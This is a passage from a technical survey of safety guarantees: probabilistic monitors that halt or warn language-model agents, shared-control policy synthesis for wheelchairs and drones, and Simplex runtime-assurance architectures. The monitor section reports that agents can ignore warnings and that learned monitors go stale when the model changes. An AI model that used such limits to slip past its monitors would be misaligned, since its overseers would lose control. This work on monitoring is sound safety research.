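It would also need more carefully chosen questions. The highest probability of success assumes the best possible choices from the current state, so a low value is a good reason to stop the agent, but a high value doesn't mean the agent will make those choices. Koohestani also suggests computing the highest probability that the agent never writes a fix. That probability is 1 if the agent can keep searching the code indefinitely, regardless of how it usually behaves.

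*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first released as *Pro2Guard*, avoids this problem by learning a Markov chain that includes the agent's usual behaviour. Each state is defined by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. From each state, PRISM computes the probability of never reaching an unsafe one. If that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either halts the agent or adds a warning to its instructions.

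One of these methods was tested in a simulated household with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. The probabilities were learned from 30 recorded runs per task.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
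| warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings look far more useful than halting, since they prevent about two thirds of unsafe runs and the agent still completes most of the tasks it otherwise would. But the warning threshold does not guarantee a level of safety. With a threshold of 0.9, 14% of runs were unsafe, although one might expect at most 10%. The agent can ignore a warning, and the Markov chain models its behavior before warnings were introduced.

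The estimates are also rough. By the paper's analysis, each household task would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to give 95% confidence that a predicted probability is within 0.1 of the true one. Even that many runs would not correct a poor choice of states. In the stove example, the state records whether the robot has been away too long but not how long it has been away, so the predicted risk is the same after one minute as after nine. Wang and colleagues recognise that their sampling bound does not cover such errors.

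A second set of simulations used driving software without a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, there were no false alarms and the longest warning came 15.84 seconds before a violation, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than one second before. The paper highlights warnings of up to 38.66 seconds, which came at a threshold of 0.7, where every safe run also set off an alarm.

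Both monitors predict what one agent will probably do, whereas a supervisor's guarantee covers every policy the supervisor allows. A new language model, or even a new prompt, can change the agent's behavior and make the learned chain outdated.

In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) come closer to a real bound, though without PCTL. They write security rules in the logic language Datalog and compute an upper bound on the probability that an agent breaks them when some of the checks are unreliable. The bound holds however the errors are related, even if two detectors always miss the same items.

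An assurance case like the one the robot papers propose would currently be hard to build for such agents. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how developers validate agents, finds that most work on monitoring describes a local safeguard without connecting it to requirements, simulation results and records that an auditor could use.

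## How does shared control reach a guarantee?

In shared control, a person and a machine steer the same robot. Examples include wheelchairs that help with steering, remotely operated robot arms and drones flown with computer assistance. In the welding cell, the operator was part of the environment, but here the person's commands help determine what the robot does.

A person and a machine can share control by *switching* or *blending*. In switching, only one of them has control at any moment, and a rule determines when control passes between them. In blending, both give commands all the time and the system combines them, usually as a weighted average. Switching is the special case where, at any moment, one weight is 1 and the other is 0.

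Most shared control has no formal guarantee. In 2019, Cubuktepe and colleagues wrote that no existing blending method offered more than statistical confidence bounds. Averaging the two commands can create a danger that neither contains. If the person steers left around an obstacle and the machine steers right, the average goes straight into it. According to *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016), such failures can occur even when nothing in the scene moves, and they are hard to predict. In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Trautman (2015) derives linear blending from a probabilistic model of the person and the machine, and finds that it requires each to have only one likely course of action.

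A smaller line of work starts from a formal requirement and computes the machine's share of control so that the combined behaviour meets that requirement. Of these methods, Cubuktepe and colleagues' is the closest to PCTL supervisor synthesis.

### Learning how a person steers

In their main example, a wheelchair has to cross a room to the exit while a robot vacuum cleaner moves around at random. The room is a grid, and each state of the MDP contains the positions of both machines. The wheelchair moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and veers to either side with probability 0.15 each. The requirement is

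`P≥0.7 [ ¬crash U target ]`

This is a PCTL formula, but the method was designed for LTL formulas with a probability bound on the whole formula. The two logics overlap on simple "until" requirements like this one. LTL can also require a drone to patrol three regions in turn forever, while PCTL can put one probability bound inside another.

Calculating the chance of success requires a policy that describes what the person would do in each state. Nobody could write this down for all 2,304 states, so participants steered a simulated wheelchair and the researchers inferred a policy by *inverse reinforcement learning*. This technique finds the rewards or penalties that best explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns given rewards. Here, the rewards or penalties depend on features such as the distance to the obstacle and to the exit. The technique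 assumes that people usually prefer routes with a lower total penalty but sometimes choose worse ones.

The result is a randomised policy, σh, that gives the probability of each command in each state. The randomness represents both the person's uncertainty and errors in the input device, such as a brain–computer interface. For one participant, the learned policy reached the exit safely with probability only 0.546.

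### Repairing the policy

The machine has its own policy, σm, and the blended policy is

`σ(s, a) = b(s) · σh(s, a) + (1 − b(s)) · σm(s, a)`

The weight b(s) is the person's share of control in state s, which can be low beside the vacuum cleaner and high elsewhere. The formula averages probabilities instead of steering angles, so the robot always carries out a command that either the person or the machine could have given. In effect, it follows the person with probability b(s) and the machine otherwise.

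This prevents the robot from taking a middle course between left and right, but a blend of two safe policies can be unsafe. In the two-choice example, (a, d) and (b, c) each have a risk of 0.24, while an equal blend of them has a risk of 0.25. The blend itself therefore has to meet the requirement.

Cubuktepe and colleagues first look for the blended policy that meets the requirement and is closest to the person's, then work out the machine's part. They measure the distance between two policies as the largest difference in the probability of any action in any state.

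As in the inspection example, the variables y(s, a) count how often the policy is expected to take action a in state s. With y(s) as the total for state s, the constraints are

```
y(s) = start(s) + Σ T(s′, a, s) · y(s′, a)      in every state where the run continues
Σ T(s′, a, s) · y(s′, a) ≥ 0.7                  summed over all target states s
| y(s, a) − σh(s, a) · y(s) | ≤ δ · y(s)        for every state s and action a
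```

where start(s) is 1 in the initial state and 0 elsewhere. The first line balances arrivals and departures as before, and the second is the requirement. Dividing the last constraint by y(s) shows that it keeps each action's probability within δ of the person's.

The aim is to make δ as small as possible. The product δ · y(s) is linear only when δ is fixed, so the algorithm uses *bisection*. It tries δ = 0.5 and solves a linear program. If there is a solution, it tries 0.25, and otherwise 0.75. Every round halves the remaining range, so ten rounds determine the smallest δ to within about 0.001. Cubuktepe and colleagues prove that the final policy meets the requirement and deviates as little as possible, up to the chosen accuracy, provided some policy can meet the requirement.

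The blending formula then gives the machine's policy, if a suitable one exists. Suppose the person chooses a risky action half the time and the repaired policy may choose it at most 30% of the time. If the person's weight is 0.7, the person alone contributes 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, which already exceeds the 0.3 limit. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu, 2016), an earlier paper by three members of the same team, includes the weights in the optimisation and can also search for weights that work. The 2019 program leaves them out, so an engineer would have to check them separately.

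### The wheelchair and the drone

Solving the 2016 formulation directly is practical only for very small models, so Jansen and colleagues also proposed a faster "greedy" method. It gradually changes the probabilities in the Markov chain of the person's policy until a model checker confirms that the requirement is met. The resulting policy is safe but may be far from what the person would have done. The table compares the largest deviation under both methods. The three smaller grids each have one moving obstacle.

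| Grid | States | Deviation, greedy | Deviation, bisection | Time, greedy | Time, bisection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 2,304 | 0.145 | 0.031 | 14 s | 31 s |
| 10 × 10 | 3,600 | 0.231 | 0.042 | 24 s | 45 s |
| 12 × 12 | 14,400 | 0.339 | 0.050 | 251 s | 452 s |
| 20 × 20 | 40,000 | 0.373 | 0.048 | 913 s | 1,682 s |

On the smallest grid, changing each probability by at most about 0.03 raised the chance of success from 0.546 to the required 0.7. Presumably, small changes in many cells add up over a trip. Bisection takes about twice as long, but its deviation stays small as the grid grows.

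In the other study, participants flew a simulated drone that had to patrol three regions while avoiding two enemy aircraft and some restricted zones. The model had 15,625 states. With a threshold of 0.7, bisection found a policy with a deviation of 0.038, compared with 0.418 for the greedy method. With a threshold of 0.9, bisection found a policy in 13 minutes, while the greedy method found none within an hour.

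Cubuktepe and colleagues then added a limit on the average time the drone takes to reach the next region. This is how far the policy had to deviate from the pilot's:

| Limit on average time | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.038 | 0.093 |
| 80 | 0.054 | 0.100 |
| 40 | 0.126 | 0.163 |
| 20 | 0.380 | 0.598 |

Stricter requirements preserve less of the pilot's own behaviour, and here the time limit has a larger effect than the threshold. In the bottom right cell, at least one action's probability differs from the pilot's by 60 percentage points.

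A threshold of 0.7 is also very low for a wheelchair, since it permits failure in three trips out of ten. In the 2016 experiment, giving the person a share of control lowered the probability of success by about 16 percentage points, from the 0.906 that the machine's policy would have achieved alone to 0.747 for the blend.

### What if the person behaves differently?

Jansen and colleagues say that the guarantee assumes the user behaves according to the learned policy. Cubuktepe and colleagues list as limitations their assumptions that people's commands are consistent and always aim to satisfy the requirement, and that people don't adapt to the assistance. But someone who notices that the wheelchair avoids obstacles may stop looking out for them.

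How much this matters depends on the person's weight. Suppose that in a cell beside the vacuum cleaner, the learned policy says "right", towards the cleaner, half the time and "left" otherwise. The repaired policy must go right with probability 0.47. Different weights can achieve this:

| Person's weight | Machine says "right" | Robot goes right if the person says "right" | Robot goes right if the person says "left" |
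|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 | 0 |

The deviation from the learned policy is 0.03 in every row, but the person's experience would vary greatly with the weight. With a weight of 0.1, the robot imitates the person's habits and mostly ignores the current command. With a weight of 0.94, it nearly always obeys, but if the person becomes careless and always says "right", the robot goes right 94% of the time instead of 47%. Giving the person more real control therefore makes the guarantee depend more on the model of that person.

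Once the machine's policy and the weights are fixed, the blended system is an MDP whose actions are the person's commands. An engineer could then use an ordinary model checker to find the highest risk that any person could cause. If that risk is acceptable, the guarantee doesn't depend on a model of the person. But the risk may well be too high. Even if the person's commands have a weight of only 0.1, someone who keeps steering at an obstacle for ten steps has a 65% chance that at least one of those commands is carried out.

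One of the drone experiments suggests that a machine policy computed for one person may not suit another. Cubuktepe and colleagues altered the learned pilot's policy by up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 and repeated the synthesis with a threshold of 0.7. The repaired policy deviated from each altered pilot's policy by only 0.032 to 0.037, but the machine's policy changed by up to 0.17, 0.27 and 0.51 respectively. They computed a new machine policy each time, so they didn't measure how safe the old one would have been with the altered pilot.

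The learned policies also come from few people, five in the wheelchair study and three in the drone study, each with an individual policy. By the paper's formula, estimating the success probability to within 0.05 with 99% confidence takes 1,060 demonstrations, but the paper doesn't report how many it collected. It counts each command as a sample, but commands within a trip are not independent, and only a whole trip can succeed or fail. A cautious engineer would therefore want 1,060 trips from each person. Even that would only limit the sampling error and would not show that the person keeps behaving the same way.

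The finished system has had little testing with people. In the 2016 study, one participant steered again with the blending switched on, and the system mostly corrected deliberately bad commands. The paper also reports that the wheelchair avoided a crash in roughly 70% of cases, but that figure comes from simulating the blended policy, with the learned policy replacing the participant.

The argument for accepting a guarantee with these conditions is that people often want to keep control even if the machine could do better. Cubuktepe and colleagues cite research on people with spinal cord injuries who used an assistive robot. The survey *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) treats human leadership of the team as a design principle. A repaired policy fits this preference better than full automation, and it is safer than the person alone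 if the model is right. But neither wheelchair paper reports asking participants how much control they felt they had, and the table above shows that a small deviation does not ensure a feeling of control.

### Switching control to an attentive person

A model of the operator can also include attention. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) combines three MDPs: one each for the system under machine control, the system under human control, and the operator's attention. The machine can ask the operator to pay more or less attention, and it can hand over control only when the operator is attentive enough.

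In one example, a robot arm must put a small and a large object into a box. The machine succeeds in 85% of attempts on the small object and 50% on the large one, compared with 95% and 75% for the operator. If the only goal is speed, the machine asks for the operator's attention immediately and hands over control as soon as it can. If the only goal is to minimize the operator's effort, the machine does everything itself, since it will succeed eventually. With weights of 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for effort, the operator handles the large object and makes a first attempt at the small one, but the machine lets the operator's attention drop in the meantime. If that attempt fails, the machine takes over.

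This solution is *Pareto optimal*, so no other policy improves one objective without making the other worse. The method maximises a discounted probability of meeting the formula and does not enforce a threshold. With the discount factor of 0.98 used in this example, a policy that is certain to succeed at step 50 scores only about 0.37. The score never exceeds the true probability, so it is a safe estimate but may be very pessimistic. A model checker could compute the true probability for the chosen policy.

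A second example, with a robot on a 5 × 5 grid, has a mistake in its LTL formula. The robot is supposed to avoid all obstacles, but the formula requires only that it be in a safe cell infinitely often. The robot could hit an obstacle and still satisfy the formula, unless the model prevents it from leaving the obstacle's cell.

Fu and Topcu tested the method only by calculation, with assumed probabilities. They acknowledge that real models would have to come from experiments, and that their modeled operator performs equally well whether fresh or tired. Modeling a tired operator would require a separate set of transition probabilities.

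### Making the assumptions about people explicit

Recent work also tries to model people better. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) study a driver following another car. They simulate the driver with ACT-R, a psychological model of perception and decision-making, and use L\* to learn a 13-state automaton from the simulation. The model checker UPPAAL then computes when the car should leave the driver alone, give a warning or brake. The resulting strategy keeps the car behind the one in front until it reaches its destination.

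The requirement must hold for every behaviour in the learned model, so it involves no probabilities. But a real driver may do things that the model leaves out, and no human drivers took part. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose testing the strategy against the full simulation and using any failures to improve the automaton, but they have not yet done this. They also point out that such methods assume the controller can see the driver's mental state, which is unrealistic.

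Another approach is to state what the person must do and monitor whether they do it. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot and a person working on separate tasks in the same space, so neither steers the other. Its algorithm computes a set of rules for each. If both follow their rules, the robot is certain to complete its LTL task. Like a permissive supervisor, the robot's rules leave many choices open, so the robot can adapt to what the person seems to be doing. It asks for cooperation only when the person breaks their rules too often or has an action available that would make the robot's task impossible.

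The method ran on a real robot arm that took turns with a person to place blocks on a 3 × 3 board. It was also tested in a simulated kitchen, where a program played the human. In one scenario, the same soup could satisfy both the robot and the simulated human, and both were satisfied in up to 95% of runs. When they wanted incompatible soups, they ended up taking turns, and with a suitable setting each got the right soup about half the time. The guarantee depends on the person eventually doing what the robot asks. Unlike with a learned policy, the person can see this assumption, and the robot can detect when it fails.

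### Guarantees without a model of the person

A safety filter avoids the problem by checking the final command, whatever its source. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, apply one to a robot arm after the human's and the robot's commands are blended. A *control barrier function* measures how far the arm is from danger, and the filter limits how quickly that margin may shrink. In theory, this keeps the arm safe indefinitely, but the software works in discrete steps with approximate constraints, so collisions still happen.

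In simulations, the arm had to reach through a narrow frame along a path designed to graze the edges. It averaged 16.8 collisions per run when the filter was on, 19.3 with a method that only penalises closeness to obstacles, and 44.1 with no obstacle avoidance. With moving obstacles, the filter averaged slightly more collisions than the penalty method (2.05 against 1.55), but its collisions were shorter and shallower. Ten people also operated the arm in virtual reality. Some preferred no assistance and others preferred assistance with the filter, but the differences in their ratings were not statistically significant.

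There is stronger evidence on human control from Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, who tested a filter with 83 people in a racing simulator. It chooses the command u closest to the driver's that satisfies

`Q(x, u) ≥ γ · V(x)`

Here V(x) is the safety margin that the best possible driving could maintain from state x, and Q(x, u) is the margin achievable after command u. If the margin is 2 metres and γ is 0.9, the filter rejects any command that would reduce it below 1.8 metres.

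Oh and colleagues compared this filter with one that takes over completely at the last moment. Their filter intervened more often (30% of the time versus 20%), but its corrections were much smaller on average. It kept failures near zero, and drivers felt significantly more in control than with the last-moment filter. Their sense of control was not significantly lower than that of unassisted drivers, but each group had fewer than 30 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

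The filter needs no model of the driver, so its theoretical guarantee covers careless and hostile drivers too. But that guarantee requires exact values of Q and V, and the filter uses estimates that a neural network learned from 12.8 million steps of simulated driving. Oh and colleagues did not verify the network and rely on the low failure rate instead. In training, they also treated other cars as part of the environment rather than as opponents trying to cause a crash, because cars could not race side by side if each had to be safe from a deliberate swerve by the other.

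## How does the Simplex architecture reach a guarantee?

The Simplex architecture also needs no model of whoever issues the commands, but it replaces an unsafe controller instead of adjusting its commands. It has three parts:

- The *high-performance controller* normally steers the system. It can be a neural network or any other software that nobody has verified.
- The *backup controller* is simple enough to verify. It may be slow, or do nothing except stop the vehicle.
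- The *decision module*, or monitor, regularly checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe, and gives it control before that stops being true.

The backup controller's *recoverable region* is the set of states from which it provably keeps the system safe. The guarantee depends on the monitor switching to the backup while the system is still inside this region.

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the architecture in the 1990s so that factories could change their control software without stopping production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a line manager who refused an improved process because the last change to the code had shut the plant down. Simplex lets new software take over while a trusted controller stands by. Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote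 wouldn't solve the problem, because an upgrade has no effect until most of the copies have it, and by then any new bug is in the majority too. At demonstrations of Simplex, Sha and colleagues invited the audience to put bugs into a program that balanced an inverted pendulum, and they report that such changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

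*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs, one slow and verified, the other fast and unverified. The computer runs the fast one, checks that its output is in order, and uses the slow one if the check fails or time runs out. In a physical system, the monitor may be unable to tell whether a command is correct, but it only has to determine whether the backup controller could recover from the resulting state. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler controller, based on the older Boeing 747's, can handle.

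### Why the system stays in the region

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, define a recoverable region R by two conditions:

```
R ∩ Bad = ∅       no state in R is bad
Reach(R) ⊆ R      under the backup, the system never leaves R
```

In each control period, the monitor predicts every state that the proposed command could lead to by the end of the period. If all of them are in R, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise the backup acts, and by the second condition the system stays in R. So a system that starts in R is still in R at the end of every period. Like a supervisor's guarantee, this holds whatever the high-performance controller does.

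A car approaching a wall at 10 m/s illustrates the monitor's calculation. The car can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds. The backup brakes as hard as it can, so it needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v. The recoverable region therefore contains every state in which the gap to the wall is at least v²/10 metres, which is 10 metres at 10 m/s.

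Switching at 10 metres would be too late, because the controller might accelerate until the next check. In 0.1 seconds the car would cover 1.01 metres and reach 10.2 m/s, and it would then need another 10.404 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch whenever the gap is less than 11.414 metres. If it let the car accelerate at a gap of exactly 10 metres, the car would hit the wall at about 3.8 m/s, even with full braking from the next check onwards.

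The monitor can wait longer before switching controllers if it checks the actual command instead of assuming the worst-case command. A controller already braking at 3 m/s² could keep control until the gap shrinks to about 10.4 metres.

### Finding the region

For the car, a formula from school physics gives the whole region. Other systems need more general methods, and three are common.

A *Lyapunov function* measures how far the system is from its resting point, and its value falls whenever the backup is in control. If it starts below some limit, it stays below that limit. The usual choice is V(x) = xᵀPx, where x lists the quantities that describe the state and P is a matrix. The states with V(x) < 1 then form an ellipsoid. For a linear system with dynamics ẋ = Ax under the backup, engineers can find P by solving

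`AᵀP + PA = −Q`

for a positive definite matrix Q, such as the identity matrix. Checking whether a state is in the ellipsoid takes only a few multiplications. But the true region may be lopsided, and an ellipsoid that fits inside it can leave out much of it.

*Reachability analysis* tracks whole sets of states. The algorithm computes where the backup could take the system from a starting set, rounding outwards so that it includes every reachable state. Once every new set lies inside the sets already computed, and none contains a bad state, the union of these sets is a recoverable region. This method can give the region a more accurate shape, but the rounding errors accumulate, and no algorithm can compute the reachable states exactly for every system that mixes continuous motion with discrete switches.

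A *barrier function*, like the one in the robot arm's safety filter, measures the safety margin, and the backup must never let it become negative. For the car, one such function is

`h = gap − v²/10`

Under full braking, the gap and v²/10 both shrink at v metres per second, so h stays constant. A car with h ≥ 0 can therefore always stop in time.

All three methods describe what one particular backup can do. A classical shield can have a larger region, because it considers every policy.

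### Isolation and timing

The proof assumes that the monitor and backup run correctly and on time. Sha lists two properties to verify for this, that the unverified software cannot corrupt the verified part and that the verified part meets its deadlines. If the high-performance controller could overwrite the backup's memory or use up all the processor time, even a correctly calculated region would not guarantee safety. If the car's brakes came on one period later than planned, the monitor would have to switch at 12.86 metres instead of 11.41.

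The 1995 design runs the application software in its own part of memory. Sha and colleagues suggest protecting the backup's processor time by either counting the time the other programs use or giving the backup a higher priority.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025; journal publication 2026) describes a system that separates the neural network from the monitor and backup with a *hypervisor*, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The neural network runs under Linux in one virtual machine. The monitor and backup run in the other, which is the only one that can move the motors.

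The first test uses a Furuta pendulum, a rod that must balance upright at the end of a rotating arm. The recoverable region is an ellipsoid in four dimensions (two angles and two speeds). The value xᵀPx measures danger, from 0 at the balance point to 1 at the edge of the region. The backup takes over at 1 and returns control to the network once the value falls below 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, it started to lose balance under the network's control, and the backup recovered it.

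The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and the control loop every 4. In 10,000 measurements, the full exchange with the neural network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest reply arrived only about 0.02 milliseconds before the deadline. The design tolerates a later reply, because the monitor also checks that a new command has arrived and uses the backup if none has. But measurements can't establish the longest possible delay, and the verified tasks need a limit on their delays too.

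Nesti and colleagues' monitor checks the pendulum's current state instead of the predicted next one, which corresponds to letting the car accelerate at a gap of 10 metres. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction, but they omitted it because computing time was short and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region. They never saw the pendulum become unrecoverable. To test the ellipsoid, they simulated the backup from points on its edge while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The backup recovered the pendulum every time, but they note that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

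The second test is a rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s on a 20-metre course through corridors. The monitor uses three distances from a laser scanner. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the backup first limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it. Nesti and colleagues set these zones by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor, so there is no proved recoverable region. In tests, the rover stopped before a wall when commanded to drive at nearly full speed. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within the 100-millisecond scanning period.

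They made the side zones smaller because the corridor is about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They justify this by noting that the network cannot command more than 1 m/s, but the guarantee then depends on the part that Simplex is supposed to treat as untrustworthy. In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's output to as much as 2 m/s. The zones slowed the rover in the bends and it finished the course, but one successful run does not show that the side zones are large enough at that speed.

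### Keeping a robot on the pavement

Two further studies show how much the guarantee depends on the region's accuracy. The first, *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), is about a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path. The high-performance controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the backup steers towards a point one metre ahead at no more than 0.5 m/s.

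The estimate of the recoverable region came from 1,190,700 simulations of the backup, with different starting positions and random paths. Within the region, the robot strayed at most 0.681 metres from the path. The 0.05 metres that the robot can travel in one control period was subtracted from this distance to allow for one more period. The backup needed at most 12.45 seconds to return to the path in the simulations, so the monitor was made to wait that long before returning control.

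In a more detailed simulation, they tested a fully trained network and one whose training they had stopped early. These are the results on a course with sharp corners, with 30 runs for each controller:

| Controller | Largest deviation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained network | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fully trained network with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Partly trained network | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
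| Partly trained network with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Backup alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

Simplex kept both networks within the limit, but on this course the robot was barely faster than with the backup alone and strayed further from the path. The 12.45-second wait probably explains much of this, because at 0.5 m/s the robot covers about 6 metres in that time, and the straight sections were only 7.5 or 10 metres long. On a gently curving course, the fully trained network with Simplex was about 9% faster than the backup.

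The deviation of 0.936 metres also exceeds the 0.681 metres found in simulations of the backup. Jäger and colleagues explain that the sharp corners created situations those simulations did not cover. The deviation stayed within the limit because there was enough margin, but a region estimated from samples would not have guaranteed this.

### Building the region at run time

A follow-up by Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026), replaces the samples with reachability analysis. A region that works for every possible bend is small, so they compute a separate one for each range of curvature. While the robot drives, the monitor estimates which bends the robot could meet during a recovery and uses the states shared by the regions for those bends. The slow part of the calculation is done in advance and takes about 100 minutes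 for each backup.

The system also uses two backup controllers. The slower one drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the faster one drives at 1.5 m/s. The monitor allows a command if at least one backup could recover from the predicted state, and it records which one. If neither backup could recover from the state predicted for a later command, the recorded backup takes over. Control can switch to the faster backup during the recovery.

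Jäger and colleagues first simulated the robot with the same equations they had used to compute the regions. In each of 1,000 runs, they reversed the controller's steering for three seconds. With both backups available, the robot strayed at most 0.967 metres from the path, so looking one period ahead was enough. The high-performance controller also kept control for longer, as the robot was on average 0.439 metres from the path when the monitor switched, compared with 0.406 and 0.392 metres with each backup alone.

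The results were very different when the robot's behaviour no longer matched the equations. The next table gives the results for circular paths in a simulation with wheel slip and on the real robot. One period is 0.05 seconds, and the last column combines all backups and curvatures.

| Periods the monitor looks ahead | Largest deviation, simulation with slip | Largest deviation, real robot | Violations / interventions, real robot |
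|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 27 / 48 |
| 5 | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 36 / 58 |
| 10 | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 3 / 129 |
| 15 | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 0 / 70 |

With the one-period check the theory calls for, the real robot ended up more than 11 metres from its path. The equations leave out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits, so the robot was often outside the true recoverable region before the monitor reacted. Looking further ahead creates a margin by making the monitor switch earlier, but Jäger and colleagues found the right margin by trial. If the 70 interventions without a violation were a fair, independent sample, they would show with 99% confidence only that fewer than 6.5% of such interventions fail. Jäger and colleagues propose adding the missing effects to the offline analysis so that the margin is proved too.

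The monitor was fast enough for the 50-millisecond period. Over 81,749 decisions, it took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. In a final test of only three runs on an outdoor course, with a neural network in control and the monitor looking 12 periods ahead, the robot needed one brief intervention per run and stayed within 0.42 metres of the path.

### When the backup cannot help

Simplex needs a backup that works from the states the system will be in. A car can stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying. In the ground-collision avoidance system described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the backup rolls the plane and pulls up. Sometimes no backup is good enough. If a child runs into the road 8 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s, the car is already outside the recoverable region. A guarantee for that road has to either assume that nobody appears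 that close or require the car to drive more slowly.

The backup doesn't always need a proof in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that checks at run time can replace that proof. The monitor verifies each planned sequence of commands and keeps the last one that passed, so a safe plan is always available. Even a neural network can therefore serve as the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft despite occasionally issuing unsafe commands. This approach requires more computation at run time, and the proof still depends on a correct model of the aircraft.

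The monitor also depends on having the correct state, which Sha and colleagues assumed from the start. If the car's distance sensor can be wrong by half a metre, the monitor can add half a metre to the switching distance, but no margin helps if the sensor misses the obstacle completely. The region also becomes invalid if the machine's dynamics change. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², switching at 11.414 metres could mean hitting the obstacle at about 4.6 m/s. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, presents a version of the architecture that is more robust to such physical failures, because the original design may not work once the dynamics have changed.

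A region that is too small causes needless switches, so Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge it while the system runs. In their example, a value must stay between −3 and 8, and the initial proof covers the backup only from −1 to 2. When the high-performance controller first tries to move to 4, the monitor runs a new analysis, finds that the backup can recover from there, and extends the region. At 6, the backup would keep raising the value past the limit, so the algorithm searches for a repair and finds that two "down" commands bring the value back. After another repair, the region reaches 8. If there is no time for the analysis during operation, the backup takes over and the system can use the new proof later.

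Other designs change the high-performance controller. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), an earlier variant called Neural Simplex passes information from the backup to the high-performance controller to reduce unnecessary switching. *Synergistic Simplex* extends this cooperation to obstacle-detection software.

Control can also switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers. Suppose the monitor switches to the backup at 11.41 metres and the backup brakes for one period. The car is then slow enough for the main controller to accelerate again, so a monitor that used the same test in both directions would return control at once, and the backup would have to brake again one period later. The proof still holds, but the ride is unpleasant and the constant switching wears out the machinery. The pendulum system avoids this by returning control only at 0.1, and the first delivery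 robot avoids it by waiting 12.45 seconds. The second robot returns control as soon as it reaches a small ellipsoid around the path, which took about 2.5 seconds on average in the simulations with matching equations.

A safety guarantee does not ensure that the system completes its task. For example, Nesti and colleagues' rover stays where it is after an emergency stop until a person confirms that it may continue. Maderbacher and colleagues can also guarantee some deadlines, such as "whenever the battery is low, reach the charger within ten minutes". The backup must then be able to meet the deadline from every state in the region, so the high-performance controller can delay only while the backup could still arrive on time.

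### Does Simplex give a probability?

These Simplex designs guarantee that the system never enters a bad state, provided the model's assumptions hold. None of them computes a bound on the probability of failure. This kind of guarantee suits a car whose braking and sensor errors have known limits, but not the welding cell, where there is always some chance that the range finder misses a person.

An engineer could still derive a rough bound by estimating how often the assumptions fail. If the brakes are weaker than assumed on 1 trip in 1,000 and the sensor misses an obstacle on 2 in 1,000, the chance of a collision is at most 0.3% per trip, provided that the proof covers everything else. The bound holds even if the two failures are not independent, because the chance that either occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

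But these estimates have to hold however the high-performance controller drives. A new neural network might take a foggy route on which the sensor fails far more often, and the monitor would allow it because every state it observes looks recoverable. Zheng and colleagues propose a Simplex layer around machines that contain large neural networks, where such changes in behaviour are hard to predict. To get a bound that covers these changes, the engineer would have to model the sensor's errors in each situation and calculate the worst case over every route the controller could take.

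## How do the three approaches compare on the same task?

If an operator steers the two-choice example and picks each available action half the time, the risk of reaching s2 is 0.25, which is above the limit of 0.21.

### Three answers to one requirement

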